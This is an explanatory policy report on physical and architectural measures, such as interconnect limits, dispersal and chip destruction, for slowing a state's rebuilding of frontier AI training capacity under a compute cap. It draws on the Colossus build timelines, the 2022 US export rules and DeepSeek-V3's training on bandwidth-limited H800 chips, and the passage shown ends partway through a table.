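# Physical and architectural measures to slow the rebuilding of frontier AI training capacity

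## Training caps, breakout and how chips become a cluster

A frontier AI model, one at or near the limit of what current systems can do, is trained by thousands of specialised chips working on a single calculation for weeks or months. A training cap (or compute cap) is an agreed limit on how much computation may go into the training of such a model. States that accepted a cap would keep most of their chips, because the same hardware runs existing models for offices, hospitals and software firms. They would therefore still have the hardware to break the cap. To address this, researchers have proposed limiting the links between chips, concentrating chips in a few monitored facilities, scattering them over many small supervised sites, storing essential parts elsewhere, or destroying surplus chips. These measures are meant to lengthen the time a state would need to build a forbidden model if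 it turned against the agreement.

### What a cap counts

A cap is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual additions and multiplications that make up almost all of a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the goal as keeping total training compute below an agreed threshold. It acknowledges that compute is a stand-in, chosen because nobody yet knows how to tell dangerous future AI projects from safe ones and a very large run is, for now, a rough sign of danger.

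*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would exceed the ban threshold. A fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms and data yield a more capable model from the same number of operations.

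Chips differ widely in speed, so proposals count them in H100-equivalents, named after an accelerator (a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI) that Nvidia introduced in 2022. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* quotes the draft treaty's definition, in which sixteen H100-equivalents perform 15,840 trillion operations a second. One therefore performs 990 trillion, and a chip rated at 2,500 trillion would count as about two and a half. The unit doesn't measure memory or the links between chips, so two stocks of chips with the same count can differ greatly in how well they train models. Several of the hardware measures depend on that difference.

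### Why speed matters as well as detection

Much of the writing on AI agreements concerns verification, which the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines in general terms as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that verification is needed because a state may refuse to limit its own AI work if it cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage.

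Detecting a breach of a training cap does not stop it. A state can openly break the cap by sending the inspectors home, reconnecting its chips and starting to train. The outcome then depends on whether the other parties can respond before the training run ends, through sanctions, sabotage, a military strike or a restart of their own programmes.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on tamper-resistant devices for checking chip use, argues that if verification works in nearly real time, a state would have to complete its breakout extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, to gain a decisive advantage from cheating. That is true only if other governments respond about as fast as they detect the breakout. If they need two months to agree on a response, a six-week breakout will be over before they act, even if they detect it immediately.

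*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower who both pause. The follower's temptation to break the pause depends on its window, the time it would then need to catch up. The monitoring needed to deter it is inversely proportional to that window. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs 12.0 months to catch up. If it owns as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The window also shrinks as compute grows. The model is stylised, so the ratio is more trustworthy than the estimates in months. If the inverse relation roughly holds, a hardware measure that doubled the window would roughly halve the monitoring needed.

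All of this assumes that the chips are known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that a control regime must cover capacity wherever there is enough of it to violate an agreement. It divides the work into preventing uncontrolled acquisition, detecting capacity outside the regime, and preventing escape from it. Breakout with declared chips is a case of escape, which, according to the paper's review, already gets more attention than the other two problems. A state with a large hidden stock could violate the agreement without moving its declared chips.

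### Breakout time and its three terms

The phrase "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. AI writers have used it loosely; the glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) has it cover the time a country would take to develop dangerous capabilities or to do "certain AI activities". For comparing hardware measures a narrower definition works better: the time from a state's decision to break the cap openly to a finished forbidden model. It has three terms:

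breakout time = decision and preparation + reassembly + training run

Decision and preparation covers the political order to proceed, the training software, the data, and the halls and power supply for the cluster. A state can do much of this before it takes any visible step, so other parties usually get less warning than the full breakout time.

Reassembly means turning dispersed, disconnected or stored hardware into a working cluster. The time needed to build a data centre from nothing gives an upper bound on how long this takes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, puts construction time at about 4 months for the fastest frontier data centre built so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. A state that already has buildings, power and chips should be quicker.

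The length of the training run follows from simple division:

run time = C / (N × s × u)

Here C is the computation required, N the number of H100-equivalents, s the rated speed of one H100 (990 trillion FLOP a second) and u the share of that speed achieved in practice. If u is 40%, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is a month on 1,000 chips or seven hours on 100,000. A run a thousand times larger would take almost ten months on 100,000 chips, or one month on a million.

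Under a low cap, a state with a large cluster standing ready could exceed it within a working day. Matching the frontier would take a far larger run. In both cases, having more chips shortens the run, so reassembly accounts for more of the total delay. Scher and Thiergart say that mechanisms should raise the cost of a violation by orders of magnitude, for instance by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A one-month run would then take more than eight years. They add that weaker measures can still be useful, especially in combination.

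The five measures act on different terms.

| Measure | Term chiefly affected | How |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnect limit (a ceiling on data rates between chips or groups of chips) | Reassembly, or the training run | The state must restore fast links, or train slowly over the limited ones |
| Consolidation (few supervised sites) | Decision and preparation | Preparations are harder to hide; the chips stay together, so reassembly may be short |
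| Dispersal (many small supervised sites) | Reassembly, or the training run | The state must move the chips, or train across distant sites |
| Component separation (switches and cables stored elsewhere) | Reassembly | The state must fetch, buy or make the missing parts |
| Destruction of surplus chips | Training run | Fewer chips take longer over the same computation |

### From the chip to the data centre

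Four of the five measures make sense only if you know how a cluster fits together. Its basic unit is the accelerator. In an H100, the processor sits beside five stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package, millimetres apart and connected by thousands of fine wires. The memory holds the part of the model the chip is working on and must deliver numbers fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

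Servers of the H100 generation typically hold eight accelerators, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's chip-to-chip connection. In newer designs, NVLink connects a whole rack. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, joins 72 accelerators in one rack through switches and copper cables. Servers and racks communicate with each other over the slower data-centre network, which consists of InfiniBand or Ethernet switches and mostly optical fibre.

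Nvidia's published specifications give the following rates per accelerator, converted to gigabytes per second (GB/s). The link rates are for one direction. Nvidia's advertised NVLink figures are twice as high because they add both directions.

| Level | Typical reach | H100 systems | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory to processor | Millimetres | 3,350 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Within the server | Under a metre | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
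| Within the rack | One or two metres | 50 GB/s (ordinary network) | 900 GB/s |
| Across the data centre | Tens to hundreds of metres | 50 GB/s | 100 GB/s |

In the newer system, the data rate falls to about a ninth from memory to rack, and to about a ninth again from rack to network. Nvidia has announced that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will double the link rates, to 1,800 GB/s in the rack and 200 GB/s on the network, so the ratio between them stays the same.

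Part of the fall is due to physics. Electrical signals weaken as they travel along copper, and higher frequencies weaken faster. Over a few millimetres, engineers can lay thousands of slow, cheap wires. Over a metre they have room for far fewer, so each must run much faster and needs circuits at both ends to clean up the signal. Beyond about two metres, copper can't carry signals at these speeds, and transceivers have to convert them to light and back. Each transceiver costs money and uses power, and a chip has limited room along its edge for connections.

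The low data rates between sites mostly reflect what operators have chosen to buy. Light loses little strength in fibre, so an operator who wants a higher data rate between two halls or two cities can buy more fibre and transceivers. Distance does add a one-way delay of about five milliseconds per 1,000 kilometres, but a state in a hurry could buy more capacity than operators have so far.

### Why training needs these links and separate inference copies do not

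An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the model examples, measures its errors, and computes a small correction to each weight that would have reduced those errors. The full set of corrections is called the gradient. A frontier training run would take centuries on one chip, so developers make many copies of the model and give each copy different examples. After each step, the copies average their gradients and apply the same update. Without this exchange, each copy would learn only from its own examples, and the copies would gradually become different models.

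When copies of a model train in parallel, they must average their gradients at every step. For a model with one trillion weights and two bytes per gradient value, each copy produces 2 terabytes of gradients per step. With the usual method of averaging, it sends about 4 terabytes, half to compute the sums and half to distribute the results. If each copy fills one rack of 72 accelerators, and each accelerator can send 100 GB/s, the rack can send 4 terabytes in a little over half a second. If the whole rack instead had a single outside line of 25 gigabits a second, the rate above which the MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster, the same exchange would take 21 minutes at each of the run's many thousands of steps.

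Unlike training, inference (running a finished model to produce outputs) doesn't change the weights, so copies serving different users have nothing to synchronize. The rack's outside line carries mainly text, as tokens (word fragments) of a few bytes each. A million tokens a second, at four bytes each, is 4 megabytes a second, roughly a thousandth of what that 25-gigabit line can carry. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on real accelerators in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference.

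The contrast has two limits. It applies between copies of a model but not within one, because a model too large for a single chip needs fast links among the chips that share it, in inference as in training. And although copies in training usually exchange data at every step, developers can let them work alone for longer, or compress what they send, with some loss of efficiency.

### Policy in late 2026

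No agreement capping training compute appears to have been in force at the end of November 2026. The closest legal measures are thresholds that trigger extra obligations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes them for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it does not ban any training run because of its size.

The United States and China are discussing other AI issues. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover the testing of models before release and a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that they had also agreed to keep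 humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, President Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*).

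In the United States, the White House has relied on a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which six technology companies signed in September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September). Some of the companies now want more. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better, but he gave no initial limit or start date (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). On 30 November, OpenAI proposed setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Inspectors could not check such a limit by counting chips and would need access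 to the model.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation to slow frontier AI development, though he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His plan includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The article also reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, even if the White House remains unenthusiastic.

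## What it takes to put a training cluster back together

No state is known to have rebuilt a frontier training cluster from dispersed or stored chips. The closest evidence comes from clusters that companies built quickly with new equipment, especially Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX) built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024.

### The Colossus dates

Fortune (2024) reported that Musk wrote on 2 September 2024 that a cluster of 100,000 H100s had come online that weekend, 122 days after work began. Nvidia (2024), which built the cluster with xAI, gives the same total and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. If those 19 days came at the end, xAI spent roughly 103 days preparing the site before any racks arrived. It started with a former appliance factory that already had large water and gas mains in the road outside.

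Both figures make the build look slightly more impressive than it was. Counting back 122 days from 2 September gives 3 May, but Fortune wrote that xAI picked the site only in June. Nvidia doesn't say how many chips took part in the first training. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood notes that the chips sit in four halls of 25,000, and repeats a rumour that xAI did not design the halls to run as a single system.

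Later claimed build times are also shorter than Epoch AI's dates suggest. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims that the company doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in 92 days, but Epoch AI dates the two sizes to 2 September 2024 and 17 February 2025, 168 days apart. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock-market listing, claims 91 days for the first cluster at the next site, Colossus 2. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* show land clearing on 28 February 2025 and a site ready to run that cluster on 19 October, 233 days later. The companies' counts and Epoch AI's probably start at different events. The longer count matters more for breakout, because a state would have to do all of the work.

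### The steps

**Control of the chips.** The Colossus build time doesn't cover this step, because a company buys its chips months before its build starts. A state that hosts the chips can order the operator to hand them over, or send police to take them. This might take hours for one site and days for a long list of sites, or longer if operators resist. Every other step except moving the chips can start at the same time.

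A week seems more than enough to move 100,000 H100s within one country. At 64 chips to a rack, the density Lockwood gives for Colossus, the chips fill about 1,560 racks. If a lorry carries ten racks, that makes 156 loads, which 40 lorries could move in four trips each. Packing and unpacking may take longer than the driving, and the state can prepare the destination during the move.

Using an existing industrial building avoids most of the work of providing floor space. For new construction, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a range of 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning for most data centres. Epoch AI assumes that interior fit-out, racks and network take 150 days after the roof is on, and it uses a later completion date if the site still lacks power or cooling.

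xAI asked the Memphis utility, MLGW, for 150 megawatts (MW), or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024) lists 8 MW available immediately, 50 MW by 1 August and a 150 MW substation only in 2025. The regional power authority's board approved the 150 MW request in November 2024, when the cluster was already running, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that MLGW was still working on the request in January 2025. By May, the site was drawing the full 150 MW from the grid, about eleven months after xAI reportedly chose the site.

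xAI filled the gap with batteries and gas turbines that arrive on trailers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 turbines at the site by April 2025, against permits for 15. So power took about three months with generators and most of a year from the grid. Work on it can overlap with every other step except the final testing of the chips.

Power also arrives in stages. The 8 MW that MLGW had ready would have run about 5,300 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, those chips would take five and a half days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. A state could therefore exceed that cap using a factory's ordinary electricity supply. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the same chips fifteen years, so the wait for 150 MW protects only against runs of that scale.

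Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling has to grow in step with power. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, in an image of Colossus 2 taken 192 days after land clearing. Several of the site's gas turbines were in place but not fully connected on that date, and appeared fully connected six weeks later. Crews can install cooling and power at the same time, and at this site power seems to have been finished last.

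**Racks, switches and cables.** Lockwood describes the Colossus network as a three-layer tree of switches, with one link per chip at the bottom. If the upper layers carry the full traffic, each needs about as many links as the bottom one, for a total of some 300,000. At five minutes a link, that is 25,000 hours of work, or about 130 people working ten hours a day for 19 days. Crews can cable the upper layers before the chips arrive, but they can't connect the racks until then.

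Colossus 2 offers a rough check on Nvidia's 19 days. Epoch AI estimates that the site grew by 220,000 Nvidia GB300 processors between images taken on 6 April and 15 June 2026. If xAI installed all of them between those dates, it averaged about 3,100 a day, and 100,000 chips would take 32 days. Three to five weeks is therefore a fair range for an experienced crew to install 100,000 chips when power and cooling are already in place.

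**Testing and fault-finding.** Because the copies of a model usually exchange data at every training step, one bad cable or overheating chip can slow thousands of chips. Engineers test links and chips, replace those that fail and test again. Nvidia's 19-day figure includes whatever testing xAI did before training began, but Nvidia gives no separate figure for testing. A state could shorten this stage by starting training in the first hall that passes and adding the others later, or by accepting a worse network. Nvidia claims that its switches sustain 95% of the rated data throughput, against 60% for standard Ethernet. A state with ordinary switches might begin sooner but train more slowly.

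**Software and data.** A state can write and test its training software on a few chips beforehand. A text data set of 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each takes up 60 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line delivers in 80 minutes. Filling the half exabyte of storage that xAI lists for Colossus over the same line would take more than a year, so a state with large image or video collections would move the disks by road. Software and data preparation runs alongside the other rebuilding steps.

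The 19-day setup depended on people who had done similar work before. In a podcast interview, Nvidia's chief executive credited Musk and Nvidia's infrastructure engineers, according to HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It*. A state in open breach of an agreement may not be able to get Nvidia's help, but it could train its own crews in advance, since ordinary data-centre work teaches the same skills.

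### Only the slowest chain counts

Some of these steps must follow one another and others can overlap. For a stock of chips headed for one building, the time comes to roughly:

reassembly = max(control + transport, preparation of the hall) + installation and testing

The "max" means the state waits only for whichever finishes later, moving the chips or preparing the hall. Engineers call the longest sequence of dependent steps the critical path. A one-week delay to a step on that path adds a week to the total, but a delay to any other step adds nothing until its own chain becomes the longest.

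Suppose a state with 100,000 H100s in storage breaks its agreement on 1 March 2027. It needs 2 days to take control of the chips and 7 to move them. Installation takes the 19 days that Nvidia reports. The destination is either a factory shell that needs the same 103 days of work as Colossus or an empty hall with power and cooling running.

| | Factory shell | Hall already prepared |
|---|---|---|
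| Hall ready | 12 June | 1 March |
| Chips arrive | 10 March | 10 March |
| Training begins | 1 July | 29 March |
| Training begins if transport takes 28 days instead of 7 | 1 July | 19 April |

Quadrupling transport time would delay the rebuild by three weeks in the second case. It would cause no delay in the first, where the chips would otherwise have sat in their crates for 94 days. The other parties could delay the factory-shell state only by holding up its chips for more than 94 days, or by lengthening the hall's preparation or the installation. Removing switches and cables lengthens installation only if the state cannot replace them while it waits for power.

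The table also shows why counting chips is not enough. With the same chips, the state with the prepared hall starts training three months earlier. Such a hall could be legal under an agreement that regulates only chips, and its owner could describe it as room for future inference. Its electricity use might not reveal the spare capacity either. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of large AI data centres at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a full site running at 70% would look much like a site that runs its chips constantly but has 30% of its capacity unused. Inspectors would have to compare installed chips with installed power and cooling.

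Construction is easier to see than the movement of chips because turbines, chillers and substations stand outdoors, where analysts can count them in satellite and aerial images. Other governments may therefore notice that a data hall is being prepared months before any chips are moved. Epoch AI warns, however, that its cooling estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

### A seized cluster and a stock without a building

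A state that takes over a complete cluster on its own territory has almost nothing to reassemble, because the racks, cables, power and cooling are already in place. New managers stop the inference jobs, change the access credentials, load the training software and start training. This might take hours if the staff cooperate, but it could take days or weeks if they leave, erase the configuration or withhold passwords. The state can reduce that risk by reaching agreements with a few key people first.

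The remaining step is the training run. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in under a month. Limits on transport or floor space would not lengthen the run. Only measures that slow the cluster's links or remove its parts or chips could add time.

At the other extreme, a state has a stock of chips but no prepared building. The steps involving the chips themselves take about a month, while the electricity supply can take most of a year, or around three months if the builder can get enough mobile turbines. SpaceX gives two years as the industry benchmark for a 100 MW data centre on undeveloped land. Getting power would account for most of the delay unless the state found a large existing supply. For example, a government could shut down an aluminium smelter, which can draw several hundred megawatts, and put the racks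 in a neighbouring warehouse. It would then have to wait only for cooling.

Most chips under a training cap would fall between these cases. They would sit in working inference halls that already have power, though perhaps too little in any one hall for a frontier run. That power would not move with the chips, so the state would have to build, find or already have enough for all of them at the receiving site. It might instead leave the chips where they are and train across sites, with some loss of efficiency. Newer chips ease the problem because they do more work per watt. By SpaceX's figures, the first cluster at Colossus 2 used about 210 MW for 110,000 GB200 processors, which Epoch AI counts as 278,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 0.75 kW per H100-equivalent, roughly half the Colossus figure.

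### Used equipment in an emergency

A government could complete some steps faster than xAI did. MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) explains that federal rules require the utility to study how a large new load would affect the grid before connecting it, and the utility must also protect its existing customers. The power authority required xAI to be able to cut its consumption within 30 minutes of a request. In an emergency, a government could skip the study and cut power to other customers instead of the cluster. It could also ignore air-quality permits and requisition turbines and construction crews.

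Used hardware, however, would take longer to install than xAI's new racks, which came from two suppliers and were built around one type of chip. A seized stock would probably mix generations, some cooled by air and some by liquid. Liquid-cooled racks need the right kind of coolant pipes at the destination, and crews must drain and refill them. Some parts would fail after storage or a rough journey, and there may be no manufacturer willing to send replacements. Installation lies on every critical path in the example, so these delays would lengthen the whole rebuild. Whether the 19 days would become 30 or 90 is a guess.

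Colossus is also the fastest case on record. Rivals such as Oracle and OpenAI took about 15 months to build comparable clusters, according to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. A government estimating another's breakout time still has reason to use the Colossus figures, because a state that has decided to break out will probably choose its best site and prepare what it can. Those figures are about four months for an unprepared factory shell and about one month for a prepared hall.

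The effect of used equipment is the easiest of these unknowns to measure. Even without a treaty, an operator retiring an H100 hall could truck a few hundred racks to another building and time each step until a test run starts.

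## Nvidia's bandwidth-limited export chips

Chips with permanently slow links could delay even a state that seizes a complete cluster. Nvidia sold such chips to Chinese customers from late 2022 to late 2023 because an American export rule barred it from selling them its best ones. One customer, DeepSeek, later published a detailed account of training a large model on these chips, which is the best real-world evidence so far on the effects of an interconnect limit.

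### The rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's export-control office restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for any chip that met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The Bureau added up both directions and counted all of the chip's connections except those to its memory.
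- It had a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800.

The Bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement came close to a ban.

Nvidia's A100, then the main chip for AI training, was right at these thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections carry 600 GB/s, counting both directions. The newer H100 was well above both thresholds. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering either number. It slowed the links and kept the arithmetic speed the same. The A800 replaced the A100 for Chinese customers in November 2022, and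 the H800 replaced the H100 a few months later.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | 312 | 312 | 990 | 990 |
| Processing score | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,840 | 15,840 |
| Memory to processor | 2,039 GB/s | 2,039 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Chip to chip, both directions | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Chip to chip, one direction | 300 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
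| Usual network card per chip, one direction | 25 GB/s | 25 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s |

These are Nvidia's published figures for the versions with 80 gigabytes of memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, confirms the H800's link rate. It also reports that Nvidia reduced the chip's 64-bit arithmetic performance, which scientific simulation needs and AI training hardly uses.

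Nvidia set the links between H800s at 400 GB/s rather than just below the 600 GB/s limit. One likely reason is that the Bureau counted every connection toward the limit, and the H800's link to the rest of its server adds roughly 128 GB/s, for a total of about 528.

The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden rate, so it would still have covered a chip whose limit could be lifted by a software update. Nvidia said in 2022 that customers could not program the A800 to exceed the limit, and no buyer is publicly known to have restored the full rate on the A800 or H800. For slowing a breakout, the main advantage of a limit built into the chip is that it is hard to reverse. An operator probably cannot speed up an H800, but can reconnect a cable or change a switch setting in minutes.

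A fixed ceiling on link rates also becomes stricter as chips improve, unlike a fixed training cap, which loosens over time. The A800's link rate is a third lower than the A100's, and the H800's is less than half the H100's. An A100 can send about one byte to neighbouring chips for every thousand operations, while an H800 can send about a fifth of a byte.

### The links the rule left alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security explicitly exempted memory, so the H800 kept the H100's memory rate. The network between servers was also unaffected, because a network card that carries 50 GB/s in each direction uses only a small part of a 600 GB/s allowance. The Bureau's revision a year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), confirmed that the controls were based on the performance of a single chip and did not apply to routers and switches. DeepSeek's H800 servers had 400-gigabit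 InfiniBand connections, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). American buyers of H100 servers typically used the same rate.

The 2022 rule also set no general limit on the number of chips in a cluster. It had a separate provision for supercomputers, defined as systems that can perform 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) That is about the volume of a hall 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling. An H800 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so around 3,000 of them within that volume would reach the threshold. On its face, the definition limits how densely an operator can pack chips and would allow a larger cluster in a larger building.

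### Training DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

DeepSeek released V3, the base for its better-known R1 model, in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s in 256 servers. The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, excluding earlier research and test runs. These are DeepSeek's own numbers, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people doubt them.

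Zhao and colleagues measured 385 to 432 trillion operations a second per chip, depending on the counting method. At this speed, the cluster would have taken about two weeks to pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, despite its slow links and modest size.

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one more that every token uses. Software picks eight of the 256 for each token. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so at nearly every layer a token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must travel back. The company's engineers put the ratio of computing time to communication time at roughly one to one, so a chip that did the two in turn would have spent about half its time waiting for data.

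They responded with several design choices, and both DeepSeek papers discuss them in connection with the H800's links.

DeepSeek's clearest response to the slower NVLink was to avoid tensor parallelism in training. This common method splits the matrices of a single layer over several chips, which must then combine partial results several times per layer, usually over NVLink. Zhao and colleagues write that it was too inefficient on the H800 for training, although DeepSeek still uses it selectively when running the finished model. Without tensor parallelism, each chip has to hold larger pieces of the model, so DeepSeek saved memory elsewhere, for instance by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

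To compensate for the slower links, each server had eight 400-gigabit network cards, one per chip. A standard H100 server has just as many, so DeepSeek's network was normal for its generation, but the company used it unusually heavily.

A scheduling method called DualPipe overlapped much of the communication with computation, so that a chip sends the results of one batch of data over the network while it computes on another. The chip still sends as much data, but it rarely has to stop computing to wait for the transfer.

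DeepSeek also restricted which experts a token could use. If a token's eight experts sat in eight different servers, a chip would have to send the same data over the network eight times. DeepSeek's software therefore limits each token to experts in at most four servers. The data crosses the network once per server, and NVLink forwards it to the right chips inside. The restriction changes the model's computation, because a token can't always use its eight highest-scoring experts.

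Finally, DeepSeek sent data to the experts in 8-bit numbers, half the usual size, and kept 16 bits for the results coming back. It also reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks in each chip, about 15%, for communication. Its engineers wrote part of the communication software in Nvidia's low-level instruction language.

Much of this effort went into traffic between servers, over links that the export rule didn't restrict, so H100 users would face the same problem with the same model. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that a token could have used up to 13 experts at the same communication cost, while V3 uses eight. This suggests that NVLink had spare capacity for expert traffic, so a faster NVLink would have done little for that part of the work.

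The limit on the number of chips may have hurt DeepSeek more. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints", which they don't specify, kept the cluster to just over two thousand. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on chip shipments, not a lack of money.

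### How much slower were the H800s?

No public test appears to have trained the same large model on H100s and H800s, so all estimates of the slowdown are indirect.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3's 2.788 million H800-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. Most of this elevenfold difference arises because Llama 3.1 405B needs almost ten times as much arithmetic per token. By DeepSeek's count, training takes 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 250 billion for V3, and both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Dividing the work by the hours gives roughly 330 trillion operations a second for each of Meta's H100s and 385 trillion for each of DeepSeek's H800s.

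The H800s therefore did slightly more work per hour, but their links may still have slowed them. DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which can theoretically double the chip's speed. The V3 run reached 39–44% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 20% of its peak for 8-bit arithmetic. The links may explain some of this shortfall. Memory, scheduling and the 16-bit parts of the calculation also contribute, and the published figures don't separate these causes.

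DeepSeek may have lost some computing speed by reserving 20 processing blocks on each chip for communication. If a faster NVLink had freed all 20, the chips could have computed about 18% faster. The real gain would have been smaller, because those blocks also handled traffic between servers.

Most developers in 2023 were training more conventional models, which use all their weights for every token and often rely on tensor parallelism. A rough calculation shows what the H800 would have cost them. Take a model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, in which 8,192 numbers of two bytes each represent a token. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 5.25 billion per layer. Suppose that a server's eight chips share each layer and that each chip computes at half its rated speed:

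- The arithmetic takes 1.33 microseconds per token and layer.
- The chips combine their partial results four times, and each chip sends about 115 kilobytes in total.
- Sending that much data takes 0.25 microseconds on an H100 and 0.57 microseconds on an H800.

If each layer is split over eight chips and the chips wait for every transfer, the H800 takes 1.90 microseconds and the H100 takes 1.58, so training takes 20% longer on the H800. The penalty falls to about 10% with four chips per layer and 3% with two. With eight chips, an A800 would be only about 4% slower than an A100, because its links lost less bandwidth than the H800's and its arithmetic is slower. Real links fall short of their rated speed, which would raise these penalties, and software that overlaps computing with communication would lower them.

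This calculation and DeepSeek's experience are both consistent with a penalty between almost nothing and 20%. If the penalty was the full 20%, V3's training run would have taken 45 days on H100s instead of 54, so by this estimate the bandwidth limit added at most nine days. The estimate leaves out engineering time, which was probably considerable. A developer with less skilled programmers may have lost more than 20%.

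### From links to performance density

The Bureau also judged that the chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security. In October 2023 the Bureau therefore dropped the link rate from its criteria, effective 17 November. It kept the processing score, renamed "total processing performance", and added performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

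Mondaq, a legal news service, gives the thresholds for the most restricted group, and Export Compliance Daily gives those for a second group of weaker chips:

| Group | Processing score | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
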